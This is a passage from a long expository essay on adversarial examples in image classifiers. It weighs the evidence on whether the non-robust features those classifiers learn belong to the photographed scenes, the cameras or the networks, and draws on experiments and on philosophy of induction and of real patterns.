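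Crawford's team suggests this may be because the supposedly robust images still contain fragile features. Their network trained on rebuilt images was right 42.2% of the time when pixel values could move by 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a standard network. At 8/255 its accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. The team then used the network trained on rebuilt images as the filter for another set, which looked much more like images from a standard network than like those from a robust one. The network had therefore apparently found fragile features in the rebuilt images. This is possible if a robust pattern contains many fragile ones, much as a clear outline of a dog also contains faint relations between neighbouring pixels.

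The converse experiment thus supports the modest claim that changing only the training images can make a network less sensitive to very small attacks. It does not show that anyone has removed the non-robust features from a dataset, but the relabelling experiment doesn't depend on removing them.

### Is the second network copying the first?

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies from Ilyas's team. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the relabelling experiment is an indirect form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. The first network learned from correct labels and then determined how the images were altered, so information about that network leaked into the new training set.

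Wallace showed that a network can learn from wrongly labeled images without the alterations. He trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, until it was right on about 63% of test images, then had it label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered images, with the first network's wrong labels, scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set.

In a second demonstration, Wallace used a network that could read handwritten digits to label pictures of clothes, so a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels read 91% of handwritten digits correctly.

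Engstrom and colleagues replied that the second network could not simply be recovering the first one's weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs. The second network must therefore be learning features from the first, which they said was their own hypothesis. If the first network's alterations used features that fail on new photographs, a second network that copied it faithfully would fail on them too. They also noted that Wallace's account does not distinguish their training set from one that Nakkiran (2019) made in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran's adversarial examples come from a trained network in much the same way, but they teach a new network nothing useful.

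They explained Wallace's own result similarly. A half-trained network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on that mistake learns to connect green with frogs, which helps it recognize real frogs.

People can see that a horse on grass shares a green background with pictures of frogs, so Wallace's mislabelled images may teach a new network through ordinary robust features. The fixed-target experiment differs because the visible content of its images points to the wrong answer.

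Wallace is right about where the information came from, however. The first network learned from correct labels, so it would be misleading to say that the second learned to recognise frogs from mislabelled pictures alone. The reply shows that what the first network passed on is predictive, but not how much of it depends on the way such networks process images.

### How much robust signal leaks into the new labels

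In *Robust Feature Leakage* (*Distill*, 2019), Goh measured the nudging of robust features. He trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10, which gave him ten weighted sums of pixel values, one for each category. He confirmed by calculation that these sums were robust to changes of length 0.25. He then trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled images, with only these ten sums as its features.

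With random targets, it scored 23.5% on ordinary test images. With fixed targets, it scored 6.81%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

So robust features alone could account for some of the random-target result. Goh compared his 23.5% with a total of 88%, but the 88% appears to be the figure for Restricted ImageNet. The corresponding CIFAR-10 network scored 63.3%, which makes the leak look larger. Goh called the 23.5% a weak lower bound, since a deep network can use robust features that no weighted sum of pixels captures. But the alterations to the training images could be up to 0.5 long, twice the length for which he had checked his features, so a few of the features may not have been robust to those alterations.

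Neither complication affects the fixed-target result much. In that dataset, the robust features pushed the classifier toward wrong answers, as in the cat-and-dog example. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-target set partly because of this concern, and Goh agreed that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the accuracy of the classifier trained on it. Mouton's team used only random targets in their medical experiments, so leakage could have raised their scores.

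### Superficial correlations

Two other commentators, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer, did not dispute the experiments but thought they were an instance of a known problem. Researchers who study distribution shift had long argued that networks fail on new kinds of images because they rely on superficial correlations, which hold in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. On this view, an adversarial example is the worst case of a distribution shift.

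Their main illustration involved no adversary. Networks trained and tested on ImageNet pictures containing only high frequencies reached about 50% accuracy, although the filtered pictures look plain grey to people. The researchers also doubted that adversarial training leads networks to better features in general. In one experiment, it lowered accuracy on foggy pictures from 85.7% to 55.3%. Fog mainly changes the low frequencies, so the robust network may have swapped one set of fragile correlations for another.

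Engstrom and colleagues largely agreed. They welcomed the filtered pictures as further evidence that networks use predictive patterns that mean nothing to people, and accepted that researchers should study many kinds of change besides tiny ones. Their one reservation was that most researchers had historically treated sensitivity to noise as a defect that better networks would lose, and had not attributed it to useful features.

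The two sides now largely agree about the experiments. But the evidence doesn't justify the word "superficial", because a correlation can fail under distribution shift and still reflect a real property of the scene. For example, coat colour can help identify a whippet in a colour photograph but not in a black-and-white one, even though it is a real property of the dog.

### What survives the objections

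The relabelling experiment shows that some patterns predict labels on held-out images from the same source and are not chance properties of the training sample. The fixed-target version also makes it hard to argue that these patterns are really robust features.

Accuracy on held-out images from the same source is limited evidence that the features are real properties of scenes, because those images were collected and processed in the same way as the training images. If shrinking the pictures had left a different trace on frogs than on trucks, the first network could have learned that trace, the alterations could have reproduced it, and the second network could have used it on the test set. The score on CIFAR-10.1 is also limited evidence, because that dataset was designed to resemble the original.

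Engstrom and colleagues say they did not claim that all adversarial examples come from predictive features, or that the dataset is their only cause. A network's design, for instance, may determine which available features it can learn.

A new network scored 43.7% when it had to learn from small alterations to images whose visible content was misleading. An ordinary network trains on photographs in which both kinds of feature usually point to the same label, so the scores don't measure how much it relies on non-robust features. Its 95.3% accuracy can't be divided into robust and non-robust shares by subtracting one score from another.

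## Whether the features belong to the images or to the network

A network trained on relabelled images can classify ordinary photographs, so the alterations must contain something that ordinary photographs also contain. This does not show how much depends on the photographs and how much on the way such networks process them. One test is to use the same images with different networks, since a pattern in the images should affect many networks and an accident of one network's weights should affect only that one.

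### Attacks that fool other networks

Adversarial examples often pass this test. An image altered to fool one network will frequently fool another that has a different design or was trained on different photographs, which researchers call transfer. Nakkiran measured transfer on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, a common convolutional network. He altered images by up to 8/255 to make the network assign them to a chosen wrong category, which worked 99.6% of the time. A freshly trained ResNet18 assigned them to the same wrong category 52.1% of the time.

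Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to the photographs. If photographs contain fragile patterns that predict the label, separately trained networks will tend to learn similar ones, and a change that reverses such a pattern will mislead them all. The network designs that learn most from relabelled images should then also be the easiest to fool. The team used a ResNet-50 to make a fixed-target training set and trained five designs on it. They also tested standard networks of those designs on adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50. The designs that had learned more from the relabelled images were fooled more often.

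The correlation is based on only five designs, and it has another possible explanation. A design that resembles ResNet-50 may both learn more from ResNet-50's alterations and share its weaknesses, even if those weaknesses have nothing to do with the photographs.

*Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) tests a less similar target. The attacks come from convolutional networks, but the targets are classifiers that use histograms of oriented gradients, a hand-designed summary of edge directions in each part of a picture. Engineers fixed that summary in advance, so training cannot have made it resemble a network's features. The study reports that the summary provided no defence, although it is coarse and might be expected to lose tiny changes. This favours the view that the features belong to the images, but a classifier can also misclassify an altered picture without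 responding to the same predictive pattern.

Other results suggest that the features belong to the network. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which parts of the input different classifiers were sensitive to under attack. The similarity was close to zero unless both classifiers were robust, and simple attacks transferred well only among robust ones. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks made with robust networks transfer better than those made with standard networks, which are more specific to the network attacked. These results weaken the case that the features belong to the images, because the non-robust features in dispute are those of standard networks. Nakkiran's 52.1% is compatible with these results, because his two networks had the same design and training images.

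### Attacks that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran also set out to make adversarial examples that would fool one network and no other. An ordinary attack adjusts the image x′ to lower the attacked network's loss for a target category t. His version lowers the sum

L(f, x′, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x′, y),

where L is the loss, f is the attacked network, y is the correct category and the fᵢ are ten other networks of the same design. If the picture shows a dog and the target is "plane", the software looks for a change that makes f answer "plane" while the other ten still answer "dog".

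He then tried the altered images on a new network that was not among the ten, and used them to repeat the fixed-target relabelling experiment. The figures are for changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | After relabelling: accuracy on true labels | After relabelling: agreement with the false labels' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
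| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's altered images learned almost nothing except the mislabelling that a person would see. It scored 2.5% on the true labels, well below the 10% expected from guessing. The network attacked to make those images therefore has weaknesses unrelated to predictive patterns, and they are common, since the attack found one for nearly every image.

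Engstrom and colleagues accepted this and pointed out that the examples that did not transfer were the same ones from which a new network learned nothing, as their explanation of transfer would predict.

The images in Nakkiran's second demonstration contain no fragile pattern. Each is all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can tolerate changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to reverse its classification of almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. The fragility came from memorising the wrong labels, which requires the network to classify nearly identical images differently.

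He also objects that the 2019 definition of a non-robust feature is empty, because every set of images has such features. One can take any robust feature and change its value only on altered images that no camera would produce. The new function agrees with the old one on every real photograph, so it predicts the label equally well, but an adversary can now reverse it. The definition therefore depends partly on which functions one considers. The objection does not apply to the relabelling experiment, which concerns features that real networks learn, but it does mean we learn nothing about the photographs from the mere existence of a useful non-robust feature.

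### Sorting attacks by how other networks respond

If both kinds of adversarial example exist, the next question is how common each is. Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks of the same design as the attacked one, each from different random weights, and averaged their outputs. For each successful attack they calculated

(distance between the average outputs for the original and the altered image) ÷ (typical distance for two ordinary images from those two categories).

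The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose an attack changes one network's label from "dog" to "plane". A score near 1 means the other four networks' outputs changed about as much as they would between an ordinary dog picture and an ordinary plane picture. A score near 0 means their outputs hardly changed, so the attack exploited something particular to one network. The team calls examples with scores near 0 "adversarial bugs".

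They applied the measure to CIFAR-10 networks, some trained normally and others with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights shift slightly.

| Limit on the change | Scores below 0.10, ordinary training | Scores below 0.10, sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
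| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Most of the successful attacks were thus particular to one network at the smallest limit, but almost none were at 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The networks still had particular weaknesses at 8/255, since Nakkiran could find one for nearly every image. But an ordinary attack does not search for them, and when the limit is large enough, it mostly changes features that the other networks share.

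The two kinds of adversarial example also behave differently. Crawford's team made examples with Nakkiran's method and with an ordinary attack, allowing changes of up to 16/255, then randomly cropped, flipped, rotated and recoloured the pictures. The ordinary examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for those made with Nakkiran's method, which went back to their original category 85.7% of the time. In the relabelling experiment, Nakkiran-style examples gave 11.3% accuracy with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, about chance or slightly below.

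Sharpness-aware training gives perhaps the best evidence that the difference is real. It removed more than half of the network-specific examples at 1/255 but did not protect the shared features. The smallest change that altered them averaged 0.38 in length with or without it, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. The team still thinks the two kinds probably lie on a continuum.

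The four comparison networks had the same design, training images and training procedure as the attacked network. A high score therefore rules out an accident of one training run, but all five networks could share a bias that comes from their design. Distinguishing such a bias from a pattern in the images requires networks that differ in more than their random starting weights.

### Four ways of learning from the same images

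Li and colleagues varied the learning method. Ordinary classifiers learn from labels (supervised learning), but there are methods that learn from the pictures alone. The team used three of these:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for differently cropped and recoloured versions of one picture, and different outputs for different pictures.
- Masked image modelling hides patches of a picture and trains the network to fill them in.
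- A diffusion model learns to remove noise that the software has added.

They rebuilt the training images by the 2019 method twice, using a supervised robust network as the filter once and a supervised standard network the other time. They trained a network on the rebuilt images with each training method, fitted a linear classifier to the network's learned features, and tested it on ordinary images. They then divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same training method reached when trained on ordinary images.

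On CIFAR-10, the robust features kept 0.791 of ordinary usefulness under the least favourable of the four methods, and the non-robust features 0.307. For contrastive learning alone, the non-robust figure was 0.433. Li's team concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one way of learning, rather than real features. They compare them to a backdoor, a meaningless mark planted in training pictures so that a network associates it with a label.

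The experiment is informative, but the conclusion does not follow, because a learning method may ignore a pattern that is really there. Contrastive learning, for example, rewards a network for giving the same output after an image is cropped and recoloured, and so for discarding whatever those operations destroy. That may include imaging traces as well as faint patterns from the scene. Masked image modelling may miss such patterns because its loss measures how far the filled-in pixels are from the original ones, and a pattern that shifts each pixel by two steps out of 255 hardly affects that distance.

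The gap between 0.791 and 0.307 may also partly reflect how visible the two kinds of feature are. In the non-robust set, a picture labelled "frog" may still look like the truck it started as, so a method that never uses the label is likely to learn about trucks and unlikely to learn about the faint alteration. In the robust set, the visible content has changed to suit the label, so a method that learns what is visible will do well.

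An experiment in the team's appendix supports this reading. They extracted non-robust features from a contrastive network and trained new networks on them. Networks trained by contrastive learning reached 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while those trained by supervised learning reached only 18.7%. Failure under another training method therefore doesn't show that a feature is unreal, since a network that learned from these features could still classify ordinary photographs well above chance. The backdoor comparison fails for a similar reason, because non-robust features are predictive on clean photographs and a planted mark is not.

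Li's team does show that the learning method strongly affects which features a network acquires. Attacks transferred well between three supervised networks of different designs (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-V3) but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. These attacks all used the same classification loss. In a separate test, the team attacked the full contrastive loss instead, which lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack, which pushed the network's output for the altered picture away from its output for the original, lowered accuracy to 33.2%. The team concludes from this that the difference between methods is not absolute.

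### Fragile parts of familiar things

Different networks can also have different features that respond to the same things in a picture. Springer and colleagues suggest that many non-robust features respond to small parts of familiar things, and they call these features "entangled" with the robust features that respond to the whole. Other non-robust features may respond to dataset artefacts unrelated to the visible object.

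They tested whether networks that had learned only from non-robust features could classify images rebuilt from robust ones. The result was clear on nine-category ImageNet but much weaker on CIFAR-10, where the fixed-target networks scored between 11.1% and 14.3% on images rebuilt from robust networks, and guessing gives 10%. Some entanglement is still likely, because robust features should have pushed these networks below 10%. But given these figures, many non-robust features could still be separate from robust ones.

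Springer's team predicted and confirmed that attacks made with robust networks transfer best, which entanglement would explain. To fool a robust network, an adversary has to alter a large pattern, such as the outline of a head, and that also alters many of the small patterns inside it. Even if two standard networks rely on different small patterns, the same attack can mislead both. An attack on a standard network needs to alter only the few patterns that network uses. *Defense That Attacks* gives a similar explanation, based on maps of which pixels influenced each network. In one example, a standard network relied heavily on feather textures and patches of background.

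On this account, two standard networks could share almost no adversarial weaknesses even if all their non-robust features responded to real parts of a bird. If few adversarial examples transferred between them, that would show only that the networks relied on different parts.

### Photographs that mislead without an adversary

All the evidence so far comes from altered images, but Zhang and colleagues studied the unaltered ImageNet photographs that a robust network labelled correctly and a standard network did not. They think non-robust cues misled the standard network, and they call these cues "natural jammers". Across 17 robust networks of several designs and training strengths, these photographs made up 3.1% to 5.3% of the validation set.

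The share of photographs that mislead is stable across networks, but the photographs themselves differ. The team measured overlap by dividing the number of photographs in both sets by the number in either. When they changed only the strength of the adversarial training, the overlap was between 0.40 and 0.47. Between networks of different designs, it was usually below 0.15. Two random sets of this size would overlap by only about 0.02, so a value near 0.15 would still be above chance, though the shared photographs might just be difficult for any network. Overall, whether a photograph misleads seems to depend more on the network than on the photograph.

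The grafting experiment points to the same conclusion. High-frequency content transplanted from a misleading photograph transferred the wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. Splitting a photograph and reassembling it from its own parts preserved the wrong label 99.9% of the time, so the procedure itself does not explain the low transfer rate. A label that depends on fine detail together with its original layout could still depend on something in the image, but not on a pattern that can be cut out and pasted elsewhere.

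Borderline images could explain part of this. A classifier always gives some images nearly equal scores for two categories, and almost any small change will push some of them from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. When Zhang's team cropped 2% from the edges, 738 of the 2,140 misleading photographs left the set and 873 new ones joined it. They interpret this as non-robust cues losing their effect in some pictures and gaining it in others, but borderline images would produce the same turnover without any such cues.

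Some details favour the borderline explanation. Accuracy on the misleading photographs rose with all six resizing methods the team tried, and also when they painted over the border instead of cropping it. Since the standard network was wrong on all of these photographs by definition, any change that altered its borderline answers could only raise its accuracy. Its average confidence on them was about 0.52, compared with 0.66 on the photographs that only it labelled correctly. The lower confidence suggests that its answers were borderline, but with 1,000 categories, a confidence of 0.52 can still be far above that of the second-ranked category.

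The team could settle much of this with a control that replaces the robust network with a second standard network, trained from different random weights, and repeats every step. If the photographs only the second network got right were about as numerous, turned over as quickly after a crop, and recovered as often when the high frequencies were removed, the effects would have little to do with non-robust features. If the robust network's set behaved differently, the difference would measure what those features contribute.

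The grafting experiment also needs a control. The team transplanted detail only onto pictures that both networks had labelled correctly, and many of these are probably far from borderline. They could also transplant detail from photographs that only the standard network labels correctly. If this helpful detail transferred its label no more often than misleading detail did, predictive non-robust features in general would seem to depend on the rest of the picture.

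### Packing many features into few dimensions

Even if a network relies on a pattern that is really in the photographs, its response might be fragile because of how it stores the pattern. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The last layer before the output of a ResNet-18 holds 512 numbers, which the ImageNet version must use to score 1,000 categories. If each feature corresponds to a direction in this 512-dimensional space, at most 512 directions can be at right angles to one another, so with more features than that, some must overlap.

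Write aᵢ for the strength of feature i in a picture and vᵢ for its direction, with length 1. When the network reads out feature j, it gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i.

The first term is the correct value, and the rest is interference. The product vᵢ · vⱼ measures how much two directions overlap. Suppose a "whippet" feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 200 others. In an ordinary photograph, perhaps four of those are present at strength 1, which adds at most 0.2. An adversary who nudges all 200 by 0.1 in the harmful direction adds 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1, as much as the whippet feature itself at strength 1. The arithmetic resembles that of the 400 weak features, but each of those predicted the label, while these 200 need not have anything to do with whippets.

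In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the proposal in a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructs them. The network can pack in more features when each is rarely present, because they seldom interfere with each other. Packing and vulnerability to adversarial examples generally rose together as the researchers made features rarer, and adversarial training reduced both.

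Gorton and Lewis could not directly control how features were packed in a real network, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features, on ResNet18 networks for ImageNet. The autoencoders had smaller errors on the more robust networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Adversarial images also activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as ordinary images in the last stage of the network. Both results fit the proposal, but neither shows that superposition caused the vulnerability, and robust networks may simply have fewer features to store.

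Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, argues that adversarial training removes non-robust features and that superposition falls as a consequence. He used the same toy network but made 30 features strong and 70 weak, to stand for robust and non-robust ones. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features, while standard training dropped none at the two settings where features were rarest. But the set-up makes this result rather easy to get. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, so a weak feature contributes about 1/900 as much to a squared-error loss, and dropping it barely raises the loss. The toy task also has no labels, so "non-robust" here means only that a feature is weak.

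Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a toy task in which they could calculate the correct answer after any change to the input. Each input number was evidence for one category, and the category with the most evidence was correct. When the network had as many dimensions as categories, 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded and closely matched the changes they had calculated from the overlaps between features.

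Their toy model also offers another explanation of transfer. Separately trained networks arranged their features differently when the inputs varied independently, and attacks transferred only 5% of the time. When the inputs were correlated across all the categories, the networks arrived at nearly identical arrangements, and attacks transferred 98% of the time. So attacks can transfer because networks compress the same correlated data in the same way, even when no fragile pattern in the data separates the categories. This makes transfer weaker evidence that the images contain non-robust features. The images still matter, though, because the correlations that determine the arrangement are facts about the data.

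The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. Stevinson's team inserted a narrow layer into vision transformers and used the overlaps between category directions to predict an attack's side effects, such as how much turning "truck" into "car" would also raise the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, the predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the results when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each category. The two-dimensional network classified only 58.7% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one. Overlap between categories therefore explains little about how attacks affect the more accurate CIFAR-10 networks, although features may also overlap in earlier layers, which the main experiments did not measure. The team concludes that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it.

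Superposition does not replace predictive features as an explanation of the relabelling experiment either. Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial alterations contain interfering combinations of useful features, and that a new network can learn from these. But the new network can classify ordinary photographs only if what it has learned also predicts their labels. Superposition may explain why a small change activates those features so easily, but that explanation still requires the features to exist.

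### A pattern in the images and a response to it

Part of the disagreement arises because "feature" can mean either a network's response or the pattern it responds to, a distinction Springer's team makes. A faint relation between neighbouring pixels may be more common in photographs of whippets than of greyhounds, whether or not anyone has ever trained a network. Whether a particular network responds to that relation, and how sharply, depends on its design, its learning method and its other features.

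Under the 2019 definition, a feature's usefulness depends only on its values for real photographs, but its non-robustness also depends on its values for altered images, most of which no camera would ever record. Nakkiran's objection relies on this difference, since two functions can have the same values for every photograph and different values for every altered image nearby.

The photographs can still limit how robust a feature is. If whippet and greyhound pictures differ only by four steps in average brightness, as in the earlier example, any network that uses brightness to tell them apart will be fragile. In Nakkiran's example, by contrast, the black and white squares are far apart, and the network became fragile only because it memorised wrong labels. A non-robust feature in a real classifier may arise because the photographs contain a faint correlation and the network responds to it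 more sharply than the photographs require.

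## From reliable prediction to a property of the scene

If photographs contain faint correlations that networks learn and that hold in new pictures, it is tempting to conclude that the networks have found something about whippets that people miss. Set out step by step, the case for that conclusion has four premises:

1. The feature predicts the labels of held-out images.
2. A feature that predicts the labels of held-out images is not noise.
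3. Whatever is not noise is structure in the data.
4. Structure in the data is a property of the photographed scenes.

If all four are true, the feature picks out a property of the scenes. The relabelling experiment concerns only the first three. The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks its result tempts people to swing from dismissing the features as noise to accepting them as real signal about the categories, which he calls too hasty (*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, 2020).

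### Noise and structure in the data

The relabelling experiment supports the first premise for non-robust features as a group, but not for each of them. Establishing it for a single feature requires measuring that feature's correlation with the label on new images, and a weak feature requires many images. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images but only 50 per category, which leaves 100 for telling whippets from greyhounds. On 100 images, a useless feature's measured correlation typically differs from zero by about 0.1. A feature with a true correlation of 0.1, like each of the 400 weak features in the earlier model, would therefore be hard to distinguish from a useless one.

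The same arithmetic limits the second premise. If someone checks 1,000 useless features on those 100 images, about 23 of them will show a correlation above 0.2 by luck. Those 23 predict the labels of these particular held-out images but are still noise. The remedy is to check them again on new images. The premise avoids this problem if "predicts" means that the correlation persists however many new images are collected from the same source.

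The third premise is then true almost by definition, since structure in the data means a correlation that holds across the distribution. But the data include the labels as well as the pictures. Suppose the online workers who checked ImageNet's pictures tended to reject blurred whippets and accept blurred greyhounds. Sharpness would then predict "whippet" in held-out images too, but this correlation would reflect the workers' choices as much as the pictures themselves.

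### The same cameras in both sets

The fourth premise fails as it stands, because the training and held-out images share cameras, file formats and collectors. Suppose one brand of camera sharpens its pictures, which leaves a faint halo around edges. Photographers used this brand for 70% of the whippet pictures and 30% of the greyhound pictures. If the two breeds are equally common in the dataset, a feature that detects the halo identifies the breed 70% of the time and has a correlation of 0.4 with the label. It does equally well on training and held-out images.

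More held-out images don't show whether the dogs or the cameras are responsible for the estimate of 0.4. Going from 100 to 10,000 only makes the estimate ten times as precise. If someone photographed all the dogs with one camera, the feature's accuracy would drop to 50%.

The image x can be written as C(s), where s is the scene and C is the imaging chain with all its settings, so the feature's value is f(C(s)). This value can correlate with the label y because y is related to s, as when whippets and greyhounds have different coats, because y is related to C, as when people photograph the two breeds with different cameras, or both. A held-out test measures the combined effect of both relationships.

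The premise would be much safer if someone had assigned the cameras and processing at random. C would then be unrelated to the label y, and any lasting correlation between the feature and y would have to depend on the scene. ImageNet's organisers had no such control, because they collected whatever the search engines returned. Even with random assignment, the correlation might depend on the lawn rather than the dog.

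### Green and grue

An imaging trace like the halo is useful for classifying pictures from the same source, but predictions based on it fail for pictures from other sources. Buckner sees this problem as a version of what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called the new riddle of induction.

Every emerald examined so far has been green, which seems to support the claim that all emeralds are green. Goodman defined "grue" to describe things that are green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has also been grue, so the same observations fit the claim that all emeralds are grue. That claim implies that emeralds will be blue after t. Nobody believes this, but it is hard to say what is wrong with the inference.

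One reply is that "grue" is an artificial word because its definition mentions a time. Goodman answered that this depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue before t or green after it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before t and bleen afterwards, and that definition mentions a time too. He concluded that people prefer "green" only because it is entrenched, meaning they have long used it in successful predictions, which could be a historical accident.

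Image datasets raise the same difficulty. One claim is that whippet pictures tend to have the halo, and another is that they tend to have it if they come from cameras sold before 2015. Every picture in a dataset from 2012, and every picture held out from it, fits both claims equally well. Nakkiran's objection to the definition of a non-robust feature has the same form, because no photograph could give us reason to prefer the original feature to his altered version.

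The philosopher W. V. Quine attributed the preference for green to natural selection, which shaped people's sense of which things are similar. Ancestors who grouped things in ways that led to good predictions were more likely to survive. In a passage reprinted in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he adds that this sense of similarity develops as a person matures, and that theoretical science eventually brings its own standards. On this view, evolution gives people a reason to start by grouping green things together, but later evidence can override it.

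Buckner classes non-robust features, which people cannot see, as non-natural in Quine's sense, because an adversarial change alters a network's answer but not a person's. He points out that Quine gave a reason to trust natural features but did not show that other features make bad predictions. Human ancestors never had to predict how a protein folds. AlphaFold, a neural network that does this, beat the best existing models on 40 of 43 test proteins in its first competition. Buckner speculates that it may have relied on patterns much like non-robust features, which would make such patterns good material for science even if nobody could grasp them intuitively.

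That seems right about induction, though "non-natural" may be too strong for some of these features. If a fragile feature responds to part of a dog's nose, as Springer and colleagues suggest many do, the network is responding to something familiar to people in a way that is foreign to them.

Reliable prediction also doesn't show where a pattern comes from. If every manufacturer kept the same sharpening filter for a century, predictions from the halo would keep succeeding, but the halo would still not be a property of dogs. Buckner gives an example from when he lived in Germany. One forest on his cycling route regularly gave him a visual migraine aura, a jagged blind spot that spreads across the field of view, probably because sunlight flickered through the trees. He had auras nowhere else in the country, so an aura perfectly predicted that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but nobody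 would call the aura a property of the forest.

### What compression and betting can establish

A weaker claim than the realist conclusion still holds. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), a paper about whether beliefs are real, gives a standard for patterns in general. Its main example is a frame of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, which produces five black bars. Dennett then adds random noise that changes some of the dots.

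Describing such a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Stating the rule and listing the exceptions can take fewer. If a quarter of the dots break the rule, the most efficient list of exceptions takes about 730 bits, so this description is still shorter. If half the dots break it, the description is no shorter than the dot-by-dot one. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He connects this with prediction by arguing that someone who bets on the next dots according to a real pattern, and allows for the noise, will do better than chance.

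Predictive non-robust features can meet this standard. Suppose someone wants to send the labels of 1,000 pictures, half whippets and half greyhounds. Without using a pattern, this takes 1,000 bits. If the recipient already has the pictures and a rule for computing a feature that is right 97.7% of the time, the sender only has to list the exceptions, which takes about 160 bits. It doesn't matter that people can't see the pattern, because Dennett allows that creatures with other senses or interests could perceive patterns that people miss.

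McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that neither compression nor prediction can separate real patterns from bogus ones. Any dataset can be written as the sum of any pattern and a remainder. How much the pattern compresses the data depends on the remainder, which depends on what other causes were at work. The same cause could produce the same pattern in two experiments, but the pattern might shorten the description of only one of the datasets. Prediction fails too, because a pattern that fits new data less well than old data is still present in the new data, with more noise, and McAllister sees no principled point at which the noise is too much.

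McAllister concludes that every pattern in data is evidence of some structure in the world, because the world produced all the data. This goes too far. If a bathroom scale reads 70 kilograms, one can split the reading into 30 and 40, but nothing on the scale has to weigh 30. The criticism of compression is more persuasive. Even if McAllister's conclusion were right, it would not be enough to support the fourth premise, because the structure could be in the camera rather than the scene.

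In one of his examples, astronomers who recorded the spectra of stars from the ground found dark lines caused by ozone in the Earth's atmosphere, and disregarded them as noise. Elizabeth Griffin later used those lines in the old spectra to study how ozone levels had varied during the twentieth century. The lines were a real pattern by any reasonable standard, but an astronomer who took them for a property of the stars would have been mistaken, because they came from the air between the star and the telescope.

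Dennett asks where in the world a pattern exists, and one of his examples shows why compression does not settle the question. He made a second set of frames that also looked like bars, but by a different process. He began with black dots that were densest around five centres and thinned out gradually on either side, so there were no sharp edges. He then repeatedly placed a slit three dots high at a random position and changed every dot inside it to the majority colour. This filter gradually created fairly sharp edges, whereas the edges in the original frames were there before the noise was added.

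Dennett thinks it can be rational to ignore this difference and describe both sets as bars. That is sensible for predicting the dots, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the edges were in the scene. A camera's sharpening and noise reduction can alter a photograph in a similar way. The finished frames do contain a clue, because the original process nearly always puts edges exactly ten dots apart, while the filter sometimes puts them one dot to the side. But using that clue requires knowing how each process behaves.

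### Three tests for a scene property

Since the finished images may not reveal where a pattern came from, researchers have to change something or measure something else. Writing the image as C(s) suggests three tests:

1. Change the scene while keeping the camera and processing fixed. The pattern should change.
2. Change the camera and processing while keeping the scene fixed. The pattern should survive.
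3. Examine the scene with an independent kind of instrument. It should detect the property too.

Changing only the scene is difficult because cameras adjust their exposure, colour correction and sharpening to suit it, so a change to the dog can also change C. Researchers would need to fix the settings by hand and preferably work from the raw recording. They also have to choose which part of the scene to change, since clipping the dog's coat would test whether the feature depends on the coat, while moving the dog indoors would test whether it depends on the lawn.

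The effects may also be small. In the model with 400 weak features, each feature's average differs between the categories by only a fifth of a standard deviation. Measuring a difference of that size with a standard error of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 800 independent photographs in each condition. Before-and-after pictures of the same dogs would require fewer, because other differences between the dogs cancel out.

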